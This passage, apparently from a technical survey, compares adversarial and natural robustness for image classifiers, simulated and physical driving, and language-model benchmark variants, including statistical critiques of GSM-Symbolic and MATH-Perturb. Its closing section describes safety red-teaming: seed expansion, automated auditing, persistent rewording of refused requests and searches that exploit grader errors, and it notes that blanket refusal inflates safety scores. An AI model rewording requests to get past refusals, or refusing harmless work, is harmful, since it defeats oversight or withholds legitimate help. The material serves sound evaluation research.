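None of this mathematics covers fog, which changes an image systematically. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on the corruptions from ImageNet-C. It was more accurate than an ordinary network on average and did especially well on blur, but it did much worse in fog and at altered contrast. At the strongest contrast change, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

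*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported more negative results. In its experiments, ordinary adversarial training could strongly reduce robustness to corruptions, again mostly in fog and at altered contrast. A variant that trains against one pattern shared by many images slightly improved average performance on ImageNet-C.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced part of the disagreement to the perturbation budget. Earlier researchers had mostly downloaded networks trained at budgets chosen to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained their own networks at several budgets and measured average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

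| Training | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% |
| Adversarial, budget 1/255 | 82.7% |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 73.8% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 80.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 85.0% |

Training against attacks limited to one brightness step gained eight points. With the usual limit of eight steps, there was no improvement because the network lost too much accuracy on ordinary images. The most attack-resistant network is therefore unlikely to be the best choice for bad weather, though gentler training of the same kind may help.

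Random noise did even better when half the training images had no noise added. With noise on every image, the network adapted to that strength of noise and did worse at lower strengths. The comparison somewhat favors noise training because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. Adversarial training helped little on larger photographs, raising accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to at most 48.4% on 100 ImageNet classes.

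Later comparisons have not produced a simple rule either. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models and found a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models of the same design. Pre-training on more data improved natural robustness. A comparison that mixes designs and training data can hide this trade-off, because a stronger model may do better on both kinds of robustness.

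Two papers from 2026 are less favourable than they first appear. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures or write captions. Two of its adversarially trained image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for the language model, handled common corruptions better than other encoders built to resist attacks. This leaves open how any of them compare with an ordinary encoder. The paper measures damage as the percentage drop from the mildest severity to the worst, which ignores any accuracy already lost at the mildest level.

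*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) ranked several small models on medical images. ZACH-ViT ranked first on unaltered images, under corruptions and under FGSM, and second under PGD, so here the rankings nearly agreed. The result changes when each score is divided by the same model's score on unaltered images.

| Share of original performance kept | ZACH-ViT | ABMIL |
|---|---|---|
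| Common corruptions | 92% | 96% |
| FGSM | 23% | 31% |
| PGD | 18% | 30% |

ABMIL lost less performance in every test but started out less accurate on most of the collections. A hospital would care more about the absolute score than about the size of the drop. Both models kept more than 90% of their performance under corruptions but less than a third under attack, so someone who saw only the corruption scores could not have predicted how much an attack could damage either model.

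### Do artificial changes predict real ones?

ImageNet-C and similar tests are meant to approximate real conditions, but small technical details can change their results. Ford and colleagues found that a network trained with noise scored 57% on the strongest Gaussian noise when the noise was added in memory. It scored 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same corruption saved as JPEGs and look almost the same to people.

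*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) was the largest early study to compare artificial test conditions with unaltered photographs. It evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 corruptions and several PGD attacks. The natural ones included ImageNetV2, a new test set that other researchers collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on the original and new test sets, but every ordinary model did worse on the new one.

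To allow for accurate models doing well on any test, as the relative mCE does, Taori and colleagues fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts a model's accuracy on the new set from its accuracy on the old one. They called the surplus *effective robustness*:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

In one of their examples, model A's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the new set, and model B's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose the curve predicts 68% for A and 79% for B. A's effective robustness is then 7 points and B's is −3, although B is slightly more accurate on the new set.

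A model's surplus on corrupted images was only weakly correlated with its surplus on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and resistance to PGD attacks was almost uncorrelated with it (−0.05), which suggests that these artificial tests are poor substitutes for natural ones. Most training methods meant to improve robustness gave no surplus on the natural test sets. Training on far more data sometimes gave one, but the best such model only narrowed the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

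Attack resistance did carry over to one natural test. Other researchers had collected short runs of video frames that people can barely tell apart, and scored each model on the worst frame within a window of about 20. Adversarially trained models had average surpluses of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two such collections. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly and the score takes the worst of them. But in absolute terms, the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, though steadier from frame to frame, were still less accurate than the ordinary version, by an average of 8.5 points on one collection and 0.7 on the other.

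Another exception was ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renderings of ImageNet's subjects. One adversarially trained model was 5.7 points more accurate on it than its ordinary counterpart. Kireev and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which training for artificial blur also helped with naturally blurred photographs. Artificial tests can therefore predict real performance, but each pairing of an artificial test with a real condition has to be checked.

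ImageNetV2 is also poorly suited to testing a fog simulator, because its images weren't collected in fog. A weak correlation between results on ImageNetV2 and results on artificial fog doesn't mean that artificial fog fails to predict performance in real fog.

### Artificial weather against real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the more direct comparison in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on clear-weather photographs from the Cityscapes collection. They tested each network on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions added at medium severity, and on ACDC, a set of street photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows how closely the two sets of scores agreed across networks.

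| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the two look different to people. Artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly, and artificial frost predicted it better. The brightness corruption predicted performance at night only weakly, which is less surprising because it makes pictures lighter. The score on the single worst corruption predicted performance on ACDC slightly better than the average score did.

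The correlation of 0.349 for fog is too weak to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that testers don't need to photograph bad weather. Their analysis also correlated raw scores, without the correction that Taori and colleagues used. Better networks probably do better on both real and artificial images whatever the weather, which would raise the correlation even if the artificial images captured nothing specific about snow or fog. This difference in method may explain part of the gap between 0.759 and Taori's 0.24.

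Correlations also describe only the order of the networks. If every network scored 20 points lower in real fog than in artificial fog, the correlation would be perfect, but a developer relying on the artificial scores would overestimate every network by 20 points. Artificial weather can help a developer choose among networks, at least for snow, but estimating the failure rate in fog requires photographs of real fog.

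Larger training sets haven't removed the difference between artificial and real tests. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared real-world data sets with ones in which researchers had deliberately controlled what changed. Pre-training raised the score of a small network, ResNet-18, from 62.4% to 81.5% on the controlled sets, but only from 53.9% to 61.6% on the real ones. A developer who tested only on the controlled sets would have expected more than twice the gain that appeared on the real ones. Large general-purpose models also did well on controlled data but often had disappointing results on real data.

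### Simulated and physical driving

When a network steers a car, one wrong steering angle doesn't necessarily cause a crash. The network may correct the error a moment later, or several small errors may add up until the car leaves the road. DeepTest and DeepRoad score each image separately, so neither can distinguish these cases.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested whole laps instead. They drove a one-sixteenth-scale car round an 11-metre indoor track and built a matching car and track in a simulator. They trained three networks for each setting, using designs that included Chauffeur and Epoch from the DeepTest experiments. All six drove 50 laps without leaving the track. Steering angles did not differ significantly between the two settings, but the cars' positions on the road did. The physical car also took a jerkier path, so agreement on individual predictions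 did not guarantee agreement on driving.

The researchers then altered the camera images during 642 further laps. They used 19 corruptions at five strengths and an attack that added one precomputed pattern to every frame to steer the car left or right. A lap counted as a failure if the car left the road, even briefly.

| Change to the camera images | Failed laps in the simulator | Failed laps with the physical car |
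|---|---|---|
| Noise | 45 / 60 | 43 / 60 |
| Blur | 54 / 75 | 62 / 75 |
| Weather | 56 / 60 | 53 / 60 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 27 / 45 | 38 / 45 |
| Lower resolution | 15 / 45 | 10 / 45 |
| All corruptions | 197 / 285 | 206 / 285 |
| Attack | 32 / 36 | 22 / 36 |

For corruptions, the overall failure rates were close, at 69% and 72%. But the failures were more serious with the physical car, which left the track without recovering on 191 laps, compared with 152 in the simulator. The difference was widest for changes to brightness, contrast and saturation, and a tester using only the simulator would have underestimated their effect.

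The simulator underestimated the danger of ordinary disturbances but overestimated the danger of attacks. Chauffeur failed on 8 of 12 attacked laps in the simulator and on none with the physical car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images vary more and contain more noise, which disrupts the attacker's pattern, while the simulator's clean images are easier to manipulate.

The "physical" laps were only partly physical, however. In both settings, the program added fog to the camera's images, and nobody printed the attacker's pattern or placed it in the room. The two settings also used separately trained networks, so some of the differences may come from the networks rather than the car or its surroundings. The attack results come from only 36 laps per setting, all with variants of one method. A physical attacker might do better with a pattern designed for a real camera.

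*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four steps from simulation to reality: pure simulation, a real vehicle connected to a simulator, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully physical driving. The study again used a small vehicle indoors, with a camera and a laser scanner. Some failures didn't carry over from one set-up to another, and the study traced these differences to how the vehicle moved, what its sensors recorded or how the whole system behaved. This helps a developer decide what to improve. More realistic images won't help, for example, if the failures differ because the real motors respond late.

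*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of this research, warns that a simulator can create false confidence if it is easier than reality, or false alarms if it is harder, leading engineers to investigate failures that the simulator itself caused. The simulator in the model-car experiment did both, so a single correction factor for "simulator error" would have made one of the two estimates worse.

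### Separate evidence for errors and attacks

A developer showing that a system is fit for use can't use attack results as evidence of how it handles weather, or the reverse. EU law also separates the two. Article 15 of the AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience to outsiders who try to change the system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate.

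Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both resilience to errors and faults and resistance to attack. Article 15 of the Act uses it only for the first and puts resistance to attack under cybersecurity. In the Act's terms, a network's "robust accuracy" under AutoAttack is therefore evidence about cybersecurity, and only about attacks that make small changes to pixels. Tests in rain or with a blurred lens are relevant to the robustness requirement. The distinction matters in practice because, in Ford and colleagues' contrast test, the network that resisted attack much better was 30 points less accurate than the ordinary one.

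These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 15 sets no pass mark for either property. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. A provider could satisfy the wording with a score on artificial fog, but that score may not predict performance in real fog. The one direct comparison found a correlation of 0.349, so an assessor would have good reason to ask for results on photographs of real fog.

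## Language models: variants of benchmark questions and hostile prompts

A language model is a neural network that continues text, which it reads as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Testers derive new prompts for it from old ones, but they can't rely on a small edit to preserve the correct answer, as they do with small changes to an image's pixels. Adding "not" to "Which of these medicines is safe for children?" reverses the answer, while a paraphrase that changes every word may preserve it. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore exclude valid paraphrases and still allow edits that reverse the answer.

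The output is also harder to check. A report has many good summaries, and two of them may share few words. Many studies of text variants therefore use questions whose answer is a single number or letter. For more open-ended tasks, a person or another language model has to grade the answers, and both make mistakes.

### Turning a question into a template

GSM8K is a widely used set of school arithmetic problems written in words. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of its test questions into templates that produce new questions with known answers. Here is an invented example:

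1. Start with a seed: "Mia buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 27.
2. Replace the details with variables, so that somebody buys $a$ boxes of $b$ items and gives away $c$.
3. Write the answer as a formula, $ab - c$, and add conditions, such as $c < ab$.
4. Draw new values. If Omar buys 7 boxes of 24 crayons and gives away 58, he has $7 \times 24 - 58 = 110$ left.

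The variant doesn't keep its seed's label, but the formula supplies the new one, so nobody has to label variants by hand.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants from each template, 5,000 in all, and read ten variants per template. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models answered correctly. Other versions of the test added clauses that lengthen the calculation, or a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. These are the scores of five of the 25 models.

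| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on questions with new names and numbers than on the original questions. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

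### Were the drops real?

A score on 100 questions is imprecise. Gemma2-9b-it's score of 87% has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 92%, which just includes its score on the variants. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the variants, while one did significantly better. It found weak evidence that the models as a group did worse.

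Even those four results are doubtful. The table by Mirzadeh and colleagues gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version the same score on the variants, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two Llama3-8b models also share a score. If somebody copied a row by mistake, one of the three significant declines and the only significant improvement may not be real.

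The test also treated the originals and variants as unrelated samples, which wastes information, because every variant has an original of its own. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and allowed for this:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + u_t + \beta_1 V$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $u_t$ is the difficulty of template $t$, and $V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The effect of variants, $\beta_1$, was significant for 8 of the 20 models. Each model was tested separately at the 5% level, so about one significant result would be expected by chance.

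Harder arithmetic can also lower a score. Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers, and measured the load of each question by adding up the logarithms of its numbers:

$$\gamma = \sum_n \log_{10} n$$

In the invented example, $\gamma$ rises from 2.5 for Mia's pencils to 4.0 for Omar's crayons. Adding $\gamma$ to the statistical model above removed the significant effect for four of the eight language models. The one template printed in *GSM-Symbolic* has the same problem, since it draws a total of between 100 and 500 toys, while the original question had 62. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points Phi-3.5-mini lost overall, but it comes from a single template.

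Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that arithmetic was rarely the problem. In Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions, 98.9% of calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a question takes four calculations, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, far less than the 8 points the model lost.

They also argue that anyone who truly understands a question should solve every copy of it with new names, so any variation in a model's results across copies counts against it. This is a reasonable standard for consistency, but it doesn't show that average scores fall. They accept that the declines aren't significant under their critics' assumptions.

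### The irrelevant clause

The statistics do support the results for irrelevant clauses. All 25 models did significantly worse on questions with such clauses. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis he picks on Sunday are smaller than average. o1-mini subtracted these five from the total.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original clauses were never published, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 questions. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and kept only 117 questions. On those, the models lost 0 to 2 points, and no loss was statistically distinguishable from zero.

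The post concludes that the models sensibly used information that might matter. That probably explains part of the drop, but a language model is a poor judge of ambiguity here. If models share a tendency to use every number in a question, GPT-5.5 may call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that the tested models misuse it. For example, the filter removed a clause about how much the same bags held last season, which a careful reader would ignore. As with generated images, people would need to check whether the label still applies.

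### Harder variants and newer models

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate superficial changes from deeper ones. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each of 279 difficult competition problems, a simple one that the original method still solves and a hard one that it does not. The model o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones.

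In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from a round table of ten, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard variant adds a speaking order and requires the second speaker to sit next to both others, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the variant wrong in 10 of 20 attempts, sometimes answering 1/12. Huang and colleagues attribute such errors to memorized methods. But someone who had never seen the original could also answer 1/12 by recognizing that the three must sit together and overlooking the order.

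*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) objects that the hard variants aren't equivalent to their seeds, so a lower score combines the effects of the change and the added difficulty. The same applies to *RIDE* (2025), which rewrites problems to make them harder. On one set, Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 53.33% to 36.67%, while o3-mini stayed at 76.67%. These scores are all multiples of 1/30, so the fall may be five questions out of 30.

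Results for newer models vary widely. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, which the paper calls an anomaly. Accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so it can't show on its own whether a model failed at the mathematics.

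### Memorized questions or sensitivity to wording

A model may do worse on variants because it memorized the original questions during training, or because small changes in wording confuse it. Comparing originals with variants can't distinguish these explanations. The tester also needs seeds that the model has never seen. Memorization should cause a drop only for questions it has seen, while sensitivity should cause a drop for both kinds. If $A$ is accuracy on the originals and $A'$ is accuracy on their variants, the part of the drop that points to memorization is

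$$M = (A_{\text{seen}} - A'_{\text{seen}}) - (A_{\text{unseen}} - A'_{\text{unseen}})$$

If the variants are slightly harder than the originals, and equally so in both groups, the extra difficulty cancels out.

*MATH-Perturb* comes close to this design, because 164 of its seeds come from the collection's training split and 115 from its test split. The table compares originals with simple variants.

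| Model | Training seeds: original → variant | Test seeds: original → variant | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3% → 7.3% | 5.2% → 7.8% | 27.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% → 35.4% | 24.3% → 26.1% | 11.5 points |
| o1-mini | 93.9% → 93.3% | 94.8% → 97.4% | 3.2 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2% → 81.7% | 89.6% → 84.3% | 0.3 points |

MetaMath-13B's result is strong evidence of memorization. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about five points on both groups. It may be sensitive to the changes, the variants may be harder, or it may have memorized both groups, since the test problems are public too. The cleanest comparison uses seeds written after the model's training ended.

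Other designs remove possible causes of the gap between originals and variants one at a time. Długosz and colleagues had models write a short program for each problem and let a computer do the arithmetic. The gap then disappeared for phi-2, which suggests that large numbers were the problem. For gemma-2b, the gap disappeared when the model first listed all the quantities, so it may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. Only two of the eight affected models left them with no explanation except learned patterns. These diagnoses are tentative because each new prompt format also changes the wording.

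*The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) cuts off the model's written working. A strong model might still solve some problems internally, so the method also uses reference questions of equal difficulty. A model that does much better on the originals than on the reference questions has probably memorized the originals. It may also be reasoning, since *ReverseMath* (2026) cites evidence that memorization and genuine reasoning can occur together in one model.

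### Typing errors and paraphrases

As with images, testers can copy the changes that users make or search for changes that cause errors. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied typing errors, odd spacing, extra symbols and paraphrases to standard tests. Human experts and a language model checked samples, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging change to words or spacing lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which was set to minimal reasoning. The most damaging paraphrase lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied up the questions in ways that real users don't.

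Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in correct answers into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}$$

$V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others, and $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance that comes from different wordings of the same question. Suppose a model always gets two questions right, always gets a third wrong, and gets a fourth right in half of its wordings. Its accuracy is 62.5%, so the total variance is $0.625 \times 0.375 = 0.234$. Only the fourth question varies with wording, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is $0.25/4 = 0.0625$, or 27% of the total. For real models, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ was as much as half of the total. This share is an upper limit for the effect of wording, because each prompt ran only once and a model can answer the same prompt differently on another run.

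Sensitivity also depends on who is writing. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy typing errors in French lowered six models' scores by 0.89 to 4.02 points. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, non-native English reduced accuracy by about 0.10 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while typing errors reduced it by about 0.03. Testing only typing errors would have missed most of the loss for non-native speakers.

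### Searching for the wording that fails

A tester can also count a question as correct only if the model answers every paraphrase of it correctly, which is the text equivalent of robust accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found a substantial gap between this worst-case score and the best-case score, which requires a correct answer to only one paraphrase. The gap remained under stricter checks that the paraphrases meant the same thing.

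Those checks matter more when a program searches for harmful wording, because the program can succeed by making the question obscure. *SPARTA* (2025) reports that some searched paraphrases read like riddles, but language models often accepted them as valid.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) uses the same metrics to measure everyday changes to text and changes found by search. The search picks random positions in a text, uses the model's gradients to list the 50 tokens likely to do the most damage at each one, and then tries them. Each accepted replacement is matched by a control copy with a random token in the same position. Comparing the two shows how much of the harm comes from the choice of token rather than from replacing any token there. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording that preserves meaning, since both replacements can destroy the meaning. The search also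 maximizes the text's improbability under the model, which isn't the same as making the model answer incorrectly.

*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) used several language models to rewrite computing problems repeatedly until models found them harder to answer. Average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems that computers can solve efficiently, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on problems with no known efficient method. Some of the largest drops were on famous problems that the models had answered almost perfectly when given the textbook wording. This suggests the models relied on recognizing the standard wording, although a long rewording can also make a problem harder for anyone to understand.

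### From seed prompts to safety tests

Safety evaluators expand seeds too, but the seed is usually a short description of a situation, such as a user asking for help with something harmful or an assistant discovering that its instructions conflict. A person or a model varies the setting, the language, the user's apparent purpose and the tools available. Evaluators discard unrealistic or duplicate cases, run the rest, and grade the responses. Anthropic's Petri, an auditing tool released in 2025, automates much of this. One model takes a seed scenario, plays the user over several turns, and simulates any tools the tested model calls. Another model scores the transcript.

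A useful test set also contains similar but harmless versions of the dangerous requests. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the dangerous requests alone, so evaluators check that a model's response changes when the request becomes harmless.

Expanding seeds produces many prompts but much less independent evidence. If each of $n$ seeds has $m$ variants, and results for variants of the same seed have correlation $\rho$, the prompts are worth about as much as

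$$\frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 50 seeds, 40 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 prompts carry the information of about 98. For the same reason, Długosz and colleagues resampled whole templates when they calculated their uncertainty.

The failure rate also depends on whether the program adapts to the model's replies. Testing with variants written in advance measures how often the model fails on that set, while repeatedly rewording refused requests measures whether a persistent attacker can succeed within a given number of attempts. Graders need checking in both cases, because a search can exploit their mistakes, just as it can exploit an image validator's.
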